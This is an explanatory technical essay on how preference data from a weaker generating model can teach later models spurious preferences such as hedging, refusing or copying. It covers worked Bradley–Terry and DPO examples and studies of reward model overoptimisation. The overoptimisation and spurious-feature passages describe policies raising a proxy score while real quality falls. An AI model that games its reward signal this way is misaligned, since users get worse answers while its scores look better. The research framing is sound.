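# Preference data that encodes the weaknesses of the model that generated it

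## How preference data is made and what is learned from it

Preference data consists of comparisons between responses from a language model. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a judge thought better. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user or another language model. Developers train models on these comparisons late in development, which does much to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. This training works partly because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook.

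Both responses in a comparison come from a particular model, with its own knowledge gaps and habitual mistakes. A label can be accurate for a weak model's responses and still, when used in training, instill a preference (for hedging, refusing or copying, say) that is wrong for a more capable model. New human comparisons are expensive, so old ones tend to stay in use after the model they came from has been replaced.

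### From a prompt to a label

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Researchers treat this model as a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Sampling from it twice for the same prompt normally gives two different responses.

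Suppose a fairly weak model is asked when the first commercial jet airliner entered service, and two responses are sampled. One gives 1958 with no caveat. The other gives the early 1950s and warns that the date may be off. An annotator looks up the year, 1952, and picks the second response. The prompt, responses and label form a preference pair, in which the cautious response is chosen and the unhedged one is rejected. The model that produced both responses is called the generating model.

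The details of this process vary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs, and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, had to choose between responses from two variants of the model, and graded their choice from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. A forced choice makes one response the winner even when the two are equal in quality and differ in other attributes. Responses can also come from different sources. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers used summaries from the current policy, its starting version, human reference summaries and several baselines.

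### From labels to a score

A reward model turns the pairs into a score that a training algorithm can use. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, ties those numbers to the labels. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is then

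$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives the cautious airliner answer 1.5 and the flat one 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The training update pushes on the gap in proportion to the probability the model gives the opposite label, so the correction would be about 2.7 times as strong with the reversed scores.

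The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore don't measure the absolute quality of a response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt.

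The labels also don't record why one answer was preferred. The two airliner answers differ in date, tone and length, and a single bit of feedback covers all three differences. Training on thousands of pairs reinforces any feature that predicts the label. Some of these features make a response better, but spurious ones, often including length or hedging, only accompany quality in the data at hand. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes this as a fundamental difficulty: many reward functions can fit the same correctly labelled data, even an infinite amount of it, and training may settle on a bad one.

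### From a score to a new policy

In the last step the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The objective includes a brake:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy it started from. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures in nats how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over responses that $\pi_\theta$ produces, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the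 penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, models often end up producing nonsensical text.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the score gap of 1 from above, the odds of the cautious airliner answer over the flat one rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If the reward model gives caution a similar bonus on every prompt, the odds of cautious answers rise by a similar factor on every prompt.

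Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how many times more probable a response has become since training began. DPO treats $\beta \log \rho(y)$ as the reward and puts that straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

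Minimising this raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

### Comparisons are relative to the generating model

The annotator in the airliner example never saw the answer that a better model would have given. The dataset records which of the generating model's responses was better, not what a good response would be. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better only than the alternatives, and that every response to a prompt may be wrong. For example, in 35% of Meta's safety comparisons for *Llama 2*, both responses were unsafe, and annotators still picked one.

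So it matters which model generated the responses. On-policy data consists of responses from the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from any other model or an older version of the same one. The terms are used loosely, and Lambert applies "on-policy" to preference data from the current family of models. Meta's team was stricter and collected comparisons from the latest version of Llama 2-Chat before each new round of tuning. They wanted a reward model specifically for Llama 2-Chat's outputs, and warned that the reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines this practice under the name iterated RLHF.

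Yet the same team also mixed in public preference datasets from elsewhere and saw no harm, so off-policy data is not a problem in itself. It becomes one when the features that correlated with quality in the old responses no longer do so in the new ones.

### Wrong labels, overoptimisation and staleness

A model may hedge too much or write at needless length because of wrong labels, overoptimisation or stale data. These causes produce similar symptoms, but each needs a different remedy.

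A label is wrong when the judge picks the worse response or gives credit for something irrelevant. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) found AI judges making this error on answers to questions about images. They took 96 responses from one model, added hedges and stock openings without altering the claims, and had three AI judges score both versions. All three gave the padded versions higher average scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages between 2.1 and 2.4, even though the content was identical. In a preference dataset labeled by AI judges, the chosen responses held 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on those pairs, the model hedged 2.3 times as much as before. The scoring experiment added hedges and openings together, so it does not isolate the effect of hedges, and part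 of the 1.48 ratio could come from hedged responses that were better.

Instructions to labellers may have had a similar effect on InstructGPT. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Its developers had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives this as a suspected cause. It is also possible that the model's plain answers were mostly wrong at the time, in which case labellers were right to favour hedged ones.

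Overoptimisation, in which training against a reward model keeps raising its score while real quality falls, can happen even when every label is correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the smaller models. Every label was correct by construction because the gold model defined quality. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their gold scores rose, peaked and fell. For the simplest method, which samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d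 = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$.

More comparisons move the peak outwards, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives and tests a scaling law in which the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data adds at most about 2.3 nats. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces the problem to the shift from the old policy's responses to the new policy's. A reward model that cannot match human judgement everywhere fits best on the old policy's responses, because it was trained on them. Even unlimited labels on those responses may not produce the best reward model for the new policy's responses.

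Preference pairs are stale when the link between attributes and quality that held for the generating model's responses no longer holds for the current policy's. The labels are again correct, but this problem doesn't require exploiting a reward model. It can arise just from reusing the old data to train a better base model.

Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, describe a closely related case from Amazon's translation service. Human editors had corrected the output of older translation systems, so the edited text could serve as the chosen response and the raw output as the rejected one. The company then moved to a model that already translated better than most of the edited texts, except on a few points such as house style. Dhaipule and colleagues call a dataset stale when, for a non-negligible share of examples, the chosen response is better than the current policy's response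 on a few dimensions of quality and worse on all the others. Ordinary DPO on the translation data had no measurable effect, as the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks changed by −0.4 percentage points for English to Hindi and −0.2 for English to Turkish, both well within the noise.

Their definition concerns whole responses that have fallen behind, whereas a preference for hedging goes stale when one attribute loses its value, so the translation case is related to the hedging problem but not quite an instance of it. It does separate staleness from overoptimisation, because the chosen translations were already worse than the new model's own before the first training step. DPO's lack of a separate reward model does not explain the difference, since earlier work that Aouad and colleagues cite found the same rise and fall in quality with direct methods.

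A reward model's poor accuracy on newer comparisons is weaker evidence that it has learned outdated patterns, because harder pairs would also lower its accuracy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in commercial use, reports that reward models identified the preferred response in only about 55–60% of pairs from later batches of static chats and 50–55% from interactive ones. Guessing would give 50%.

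### The hedging example

The airliner pair illustrates what can happen across a whole dataset. A weak model might answer factual questions either confidently or with a hedge. Its confident answers are usually wrong, while its hedged ones at least warn the reader, so careful labellers rightly prefer the hedged ones most of the time. A reward model trained on their labels learns to score hedging highly. If a stronger model then replaces the weak one, its confident answers are mostly correct, and a hedge usually just casts doubt on a good answer, but the reward model still gives it a bonus.

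Data from a different generating model could have had the opposite effect. Casper and colleagues describe a base model in which sounding confident and being correct go together, so the reward model learns to favour confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five recent reward models and found that all of them tended to score a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. The models' accuracy in picking out correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The AI judges that Liang and colleagues tested erred in the other direction, so the hedging example shows how a bias can arise but does not predict which way any given reward model will lean.

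## How correct labels can teach a preference that later becomes wrong

Adding numbers to the hedging example lets us follow the reversal from the labels to the trained policy. The numbers are made up for illustration.

### The hedging example in numbers

Suppose a model produces one confident response and one hedged response to each of a set of factual questions. Labellers check the facts and pick the correct response. If both are correct or both are wrong, they flip a coin. Hedged responses are correct 60% of the time, whichever model writes them. A weak model's confident responses are correct 30% of the time. Whether one response in a pair is correct is independent of whether the other is.

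Labellers prefer the confident response when it is correct and the hedged one is wrong, which happens in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of pairs. In another 46% of pairs, both are correct or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), and labellers choose at random, picking the confident one half the time. They therefore prefer the confident response in 12% + 23% = 35% of all pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, here ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62. A reward model whose only input is confidence will learn to score confident responses 0.62 below hedged ones.

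Now suppose a stronger model generates the responses, and its confident answers are correct 90% of the time. The confident response wins outright in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and half of the ties add another 29%, so labellers now prefer it 65% of the time (log-odds +0.62). They apply the same standard as before, and confidence itself never affects their choice.

The old reward model still scores the hedged response higher in every pair. This matched 65% of the labels on the weak model's pairs but matches only 35% on the strong model's. Its average loss on those pairs is 0.83, worse than the 0.69 for a reward model that gives every response the same score.

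Training the strong model against this reward model makes its answers worse. Suppose that each model starts out answering confidently half the time, that β is 0.5, and that training changes only how often the model hedges. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of a confident answer are multiplied by $e^{-0.62/0.5} \approx 0.29$, so the share of confident answers drops from 50% to 22%. The weak model's share of acceptable answers rises from 45% to 53%, but the strong model's falls from 75% to 67%. A reward model fitted to the strong model's own pairs would have raised the strong model's share to 83%.

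### When the reward model can partly check answers

A reward model can use the whole text, and a large one also contains a lot of factual knowledge, so it might score correctness directly and ignore confidence. Suppose it can estimate whether each response is correct, and is right 80% of the time for confident and hedged responses alike. The table gives the share of pairs in which labellers prefer the confident response, with log-odds in brackets.

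| Which responses the estimate marks as correct | Weak model's pairs | Strong model's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 39% (−0.46) | 56% (+0.23) |
| Neither | 41% (−0.36) | 71% (+0.89) |
| Only the confident one | 68% (+0.75) | 85% (+1.74) |
| Only the hedged one | 12% (−1.99) | 42% (−0.33) |

The top two rows isolate the effect of confidence because the estimate does not favor either response there. On the weak model's pairs, the penalty on confidence shrinks from −0.62 to between −0.36 and −0.46. It persists because the estimate makes mistakes, and confidence helps predict them. When an answer from the weak model looks correct, it is actually correct only 63% of the time if it is confident, compared with 86% if it is hedged. A reward model trained to predict labels will use that difference.

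Adding confidence to the estimate raises agreement with the labels on the weak model's pairs from 66% to 71%. On the strong model's pairs, the same learned rule agrees with 58% of the labels, while the estimate alone would agree with 63% if a coin flip decided the pairs it doesn't separate.

A more accurate estimate reduces the penalty, which reaches zero only when the estimate is perfect. If the estimate were right 95% of the time, the penalties in the top two rows would be −0.15 and −0.10.

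### How training puts weight on a spurious attribute

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for any number of attributes. It represents each response as a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, which is split into causal features $\phi_c$, which determine how good the response is, and spurious features $\phi_s$. In the hedging example, correctness is the causal feature and confidence is the spurious one (1 for a confident response, 0 for a hedged one).

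The policy in their analysis is log-linear, which means that the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$, where $\theta$ holds one weight for each feature. Write $\tilde\theta$ for the change in the weights since the start of training, and $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The DPO loss on one pair is then

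$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi\big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Setting β to 1 and starting from zero weights gives the usual loss for a linear reward model, so the analysis also applies to reward models.

Two averages over the training pairs determine the learned preference. The first, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, is the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses. It has a causal part $\mu_c$ and a spurious part $\mu_s$. The second, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$, measures how large these differences are and how they occur together. Its block $\Sigma_{cc}$ covers the causal features, $\Sigma_{ss}$ covers the spurious ones, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ (or its transpose $\Sigma_{sc}$) covers the products of causal and spurious differences.

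The first training step moves the weights in the direction of $\mu$. On the weak model's pairs, using the 80% estimate as a proxy for correctness, $\mu_c$ is 0.32 and $\mu_s$ is −0.30. The first step therefore lowers the weight on confidence almost as much as it raises the weight on correctness.

Later steps could in principle undo this. To find where training settles, Moya and colleagues replace the curve $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, which is within 0.02 of it when $z$ lies between −1 and 1. The gradient is then zero when $\Sigma\tilde\theta^\star = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu$. Solving for the spurious weights gives

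$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,V^{-1}\Big[\underbrace{\mu_s}_{\text{mean bias}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c}_{\text{correlation leakage}}\Big]$$

Here $V = \Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{cs}$ is the variation in the spurious features that the causal features do not account for.

Mean bias arises when chosen responses have, on average, more or less of a spurious attribute than rejected ones. The weak model's chosen responses are less confident than its rejected ones, so this term lowers the weight on confidence. Correlation leakage arises when the spurious attribute is correlated with a causal one. This term has a minus sign, so it often works against mean bias. In the example, hedged answers win partly because they are more often correct, so once the model gives weight to correctness, hedging explains less of their success.

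With one causal and one spurious feature, all of these quantities are single numbers. The table lists their values for β = 1, rounded to two places. $\Sigma_{ss}$ is 1 throughout, and both terms include the factor $\tfrac{2}{\beta}V^{-1}$ that multiplies the bracket.

| | Weak model, correctness fully known | Weak model, 80% estimate | Strong model, 80% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_c$ | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
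| $\mu_s$ | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| $\Sigma_{cc}$ | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| $\Sigma_{cs}$ | −0.30 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| Mean-bias term | −0.72 | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Leakage term | +0.72 | +0.24 | −0.21 |
| Weight on confidence | 0 | −0.40 | +0.44 |

Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that if $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ is nonzero, the spurious weights at this optimum are "generically" nonzero, meaning they vanish only if the two terms cancel exactly. For example, even if chosen and rejected responses were equally confident on average, confidence would still gain weight if it correlated with correctness.

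The result assumes that the features are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network changes its features as it learns. The margins $\beta\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ must also be small for the straight line to be a good approximation. In the middle column above they reach about 1.5, and minimising the exact loss would give confidence a weight of about −0.49 instead of −0.40. Moya and colleagues likewise found that the uncorrected formula underestimated spurious weights in simulations with large margins. They also assume that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed would not change anyone's preference. This excludes labellers who simply like hedging, so the theorem covers correct labels.

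### When the two terms cancel

The terms do cancel in the first column of the table. The qualifier "generically" assumes that $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can take any values independently of each other, but the two averages are linked when the causal features available to the model fully explain the labels. By a standard result in statistics, logistic regression assigns a feature zero weight when it is given unlimited data from a logistic model in which that feature has no effect. A spurious attribute can therefore be strongly correlated with the labels and still get no weight.

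In one simulation, Moya and colleagues drew correlated causal and spurious features, generated labels from the causal features alone, and trained for 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs. The weight on the spurious features rose and then gradually fell, but it ended above the level their formula predicted. They attribute the mismatch to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. One would also expect a rise and then a decline if early training picks up the correlation and later training slowly removes it. In another of their simulations, the artificial labeller rewarded the spurious features directly. Those labels would count as wrong by the standard used here, so the spurious weights in that run provide little evidence about the effect of correct labels.

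With correct labels, then, a spurious attribute keeps its weight mainly when the model's measure of quality doesn't fully explain the labels. In the middle column, for example, the 80% estimate reduces the leakage term from +0.72 to +0.24 but hardly changes the mean-bias term.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The optimum depends on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which are properties of the distribution the pairs come from. A larger sample from that distribution brings the trained weights closer to the optimum but doesn't move the optimum. If the best weight on confidence for the weak model's pairs is −0.40, training on a million more of those pairs will only bring the trained weight closer to −0.40.

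Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $P$ be the distribution of training pairs and $Q$ the distribution the model meets later. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that weights $\theta$ give to the correct choice on pairs from $Q$. The shortfall of the trained weights compared with the best weights for $Q$ is at most

$$\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \text{estimation error}$$

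where $\theta_Q^\star$ is best for $Q$ and $\theta_{\text{train}}$ is what unlimited data from $P$ would produce. Apart from a small contribution from regularisation, the estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term does not depend on the number of pairs at all.

A spurious weight does no harm as long as the attribute keeps its old relation to the labels. Moya and colleagues show that, if the average causal difference stays the same, the average log-probability changes by approximately

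$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big)$$

In the hedging example, $\mu_s$ goes from −0.30 to +0.30, and the weight on confidence is −0.40. Confidence contributes 0.5 × (−0.40) × 0.60 = −0.12, which is not the whole difference because the causal average also changes a little. The weight improves predictions while the weak model remains in use. It becomes an error when the stronger model replaces the weak one, although neither the reward model nor the data has changed.

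A correlation can also fade without reversing. The attribute then adds noise to scores but doesn't consistently push them in the wrong direction. Moya and colleagues give hedging as a hypothetical example. If safe responses in the training data tend to hedge and later ones don't, the model will underrate direct answers that are safe. If unsafe responses later hedge more than safe ones do, the model may rate the unsafe responses as safe. They did not measure either case.

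Their experiments with neural networks do support the claim about data size. In one, a small network compared simulated items, each with a hidden quality score. Its inputs were a scrambled mixture of causal features, which measured quality with a lot of noise, and spurious features, one of which tracked quality much more closely. On test pairs where the spurious correlations were reversed, the network picked the better item only about 25% of the time, well below chance. Accuracy stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This setup resembles the hedging example with an imperfect estimate of correctness, since the closely tracking spurious feature contained information about quality that the causal features lacked.

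In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, read descriptions of two hotels and recommended one to a traveller. Only price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities affected which hotel was better, and every label followed from them. In the training data, hotel quality had a correlation of 0.99 with irrelevant advantages such as newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees. After DPO on 5,000 pairs, the model chose correctly on 92% of similar pairs. Accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant attributes had no relation to quality and to 64% when the relation was reversed.

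In the hotel experiment, a language model learned a harmful shortcut from labels that were all correct, but the experiment differs considerably from the hedging case. The researchers built the correlations into the data and then reversed them, and the correlation of 0.99 is probably much stronger than most in real preference data. None of these experiments replaced the generating model with a more capable one.

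### Reward models that fit best where they were trained

Ackermann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without dividing attributes into causal and spurious. They argue that an imperfect reward model fits best on the responses it was trained on, which can be written as an inequality.

Let $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs sampled from policy $\pi$. With unlimited labels on responses from the original policy $\pi^1$, training finds $\theta^\circ$, which minimises $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}$. For a later policy $\pi^i$, the best parameters are $\theta^*$, which minimise $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$. It follows from the definition of $\theta^*$ that

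$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are equal when the policy has not changed, which in normal training is true only at the first step. After that, they usually differ. The policy learns from the reward model's scores, so the error carries over into the policy's updates. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

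The reward model that uses only confidence is an extreme case, because it has a single parameter. The best value for that parameter is −0.62 on the weak model's pairs and +0.62 on the strong model's. On the strong model's pairs, the loss is 0.83 at −0.62 and 0.65 at +0.62.

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift under misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Misspecification means that the model cannot represent that rule. The gap depends on both conditions. If the model could reproduce human judgement exactly, the same parameters would minimise the loss for both the old and new policies, and the gap would disappear.

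Labellers apply the same rule even when the preference for hedging has reversed. They judge the full response against the facts and pick the correct answer. A reward model that can detect only confidence has much less information, and the relation between confidence and the labels does reverse. Because the labellers' rule stays constant, importance weighting can work as a remedy. It gives more weight to old pairs that the new policy would be likely to produce.

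Ackermann and colleagues consider a policy that drifts away from its starting point during reinforcement learning. Switching to a different base model is a more abrupt change, but the inequality holds for any two distributions of responses, so it covers that case too. The inequality does not show how large the gap will be, and in principle the gap could be negligible for a large reward model and a modest change of policy.

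### Whether a good enough judge would avoid the problem

A serious objection is that a labeller who can tell right answers from wrong ones doesn't need to take hedging into account, and neither would a reward model with the same ability. On this view, the old comparisons are fine and the problem is weak reward models, which will improve.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument for a different type of model. A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, instead of scoring one response at a time. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern of preferences, training makes this prediction equal to the share of people who prefer the first response. That share depends on the two responses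 and the people judging them, not on which model produced the responses.

A single score does not always have this property. Munos and colleagues prove that when a given model generates the responses, the best Bradley–Terry reward model reproduces each response's average win rate against that model's responses. When human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a response's score therefore depends on which responses it was compared with, much as a chess player's rating can depend on the pool of players.

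In one of their examples, three judges each rank three responses, A, B and C, in a consistent order. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the generating model produces the three responses equally often, each wins half of its comparisons on average, and the reward model gives them equal scores. If it instead produces B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each, A is compared with B more often and usually wins, so A's average win rate rises to 54%, while C's falls to 46%. The reward model now scores A above C, even though two of the three judges still prefer C.

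A pairwise model would get all three comparisons right in either case. Munos and colleagues argue that this helps with iterated RLHF. In their view, a reward model must be completely relearned after each round because the responses have shifted, while a preference model can stay in use and improve as new comparisons come in. They acknowledge that with an approximate model or finite data, the learned preferences may still depend on which responses were common in the dataset, but they expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model. Their text summarisation experiments don't test that expectation, because they compare the resulting policies with one another.

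Comparing two responses directly does not solve the hedging problem, however, because the model still lacks the fact that decided the label, which is whether each answer is correct. Suppose a pairwise model can detect only which response is confident. It will predict that people prefer the confident response 35% of the time if it is trained on the weak model's pairs, and 65% of the time if it is trained on the strong model's. Adding the 80% estimate of correctness as an input makes its predictions match the first table in this section, but they still differ between the two generating models. An ordinary reward model that received the correctness of each answer as an input would avoid the error in this example, since one score per response is enough to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The pairwise format removes errors that come from reducing preferences to a single score, but it does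 not supply the missing information about correctness.

The broader objection, that a perfect judge would not need the proxy, is correct. In the first column of the feature table, where correctness is fully known, the weight on confidence is zero. In practice, a reward model would have to meet three conditions to judge this well. It must have the information that decided the labels, including facts that a labeller may have looked up and that appear nowhere in the response. It must be able to represent the labellers' rule. Its training data must also include enough of the kinds of response that the new model will produce.

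The data must also contain cases in which quality and the proxy disagree. The hotel experiment suggests that a shortage of such cases can be an obstacle even when the necessary information is available. The text included all the attributes that determined the better hotel, but Llama still relied partly on the irrelevant ones. With a correlation of 0.99, few training pairs would have penalised it for doing so. In a smaller simulation by Moya and colleagues, one causal and one spurious feature always changed together, so no number of these comparisons could have shown which one mattered. In the hedging example, 12% of the weak model's pairs do contain a correct confident answer beside a wrong hedged one. A reward model that could recognise those pairs would have evidence that confidence is not a fault.

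Current reward models will fall further short of this standard on some tasks than on others. Judging by the numbers above, any leftover preference for hedging should be small on questions that a reward model can answer reliably. It should be larger on questions near the limit of the reward model's knowledge, where surface features are the best evidence it has. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on hedged correct answers, so the scores depended on more than correctness. The drop does not show whether this dependence came from the weaknesses of an earlier generating model, labellers' tastes or something else in training.

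## Finding the attributes that reflect the generating model's failures

The hedging example used so far is invented, but several real attributes have a similar history. Summaries that copied their source, flat refusals and "I don't know" answers all won comparisons partly because the model's other responses were worse. In mathematics, one common method of labelling solution steps makes each label depend, by design, on a particular model's ability. These cases suggest what to look for in a dataset, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

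### Copying in summaries

In 2019, language models could write fluent summaries but often got the facts wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then checked 30 summaries of each kind by hand. Without further training, the model was faithful to the source in only 6 of 30 summaries of each kind. Supervised training on human-written summaries raised this to 8 for posts and 19 for articles. When the supervised model paraphrased, it often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one.

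Labellers then picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, and did not mention copying. After reinforcement learning on 60,000 of these labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Its summaries were now accurate in 26 of 30 cases for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers", because they skipped greetings at the start of a post and varied which sentences they copied.

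One of their explanations closely matches the hedging example. The original model sometimes copied, and the copied sentences were accurate, so training reinforced copying. On this account, the labels were right, and copying was the best the model could do.

But the model's habit of garbling facts can't be the whole explanation, because copying also beat human-written summaries. A baseline that took the first three sentences of a Reddit post beat the supervised model's summary 97% to 3%, and it beat the human-written summary by the same margin. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The labellers agreed with the researchers on only 46% of Reddit comparisons. Guessing would give 25%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

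OpenAI's follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and monitored its labellers much more closely. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. These labellers rated simple copying baselines poorly on Reddit posts, so labeller habits probably explain much of the 2019 result. On news articles, they still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and they had good reason to. The researchers reread the 20 comparisons (of 143) with the widest margins and found that 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article.

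In the follow-up, the researchers also recorded how labellers' choices related to several attributes, separately for pairs from three models. They measured copying by how much of a summary's sequence of word pairs also appeared, in order, in the post. The table gives the percentage (with standard errors) of Reddit pairs in which labellers picked the summary with more of each attribute. ROUGE is an automatic score for word overlap with a human-written summary.

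| Summary with more of this attribute | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B model trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 58.0 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 2.1 |
| Length | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 |
| Probability under the 1.3B supervised model | 58.7 ± 2.0 | 54.5 ± 1.2 | 48.0 ± 2.2 |

On the weakest model's pairs, the researchers picked the summary that copied more 62.3% of the time (± 4.1), so hurried labelling is unlikely to explain the preference. Labellers picked that summary 58.0% of the time on the weakest model's pairs and 52.7% on the best model's, which is close to chance. The drop is about 2.2 times its standard error. Labellers also agreed with one another less often on the best model's pairs, which would weaken the link between the labels and any attribute. But length remained linked to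 the labels, so noisier labels probably do not explain the whole decline in the preference for copying.

The changes in the trained models also fit the idea. On Reddit posts, training on feedback raised the copying score of the 1.3B model from 49.0% to 53.3% and lowered that of the 6.7B model from 48.9% to 46.0%. The gap was wider on news, where the smaller model's score rose from 59.5% to 64.8% and the larger model's fell from 56.9% to 51.2%. However, each model trained against a reward model of its own size, so the smaller reward model may simply have relied more on copying as a cue.

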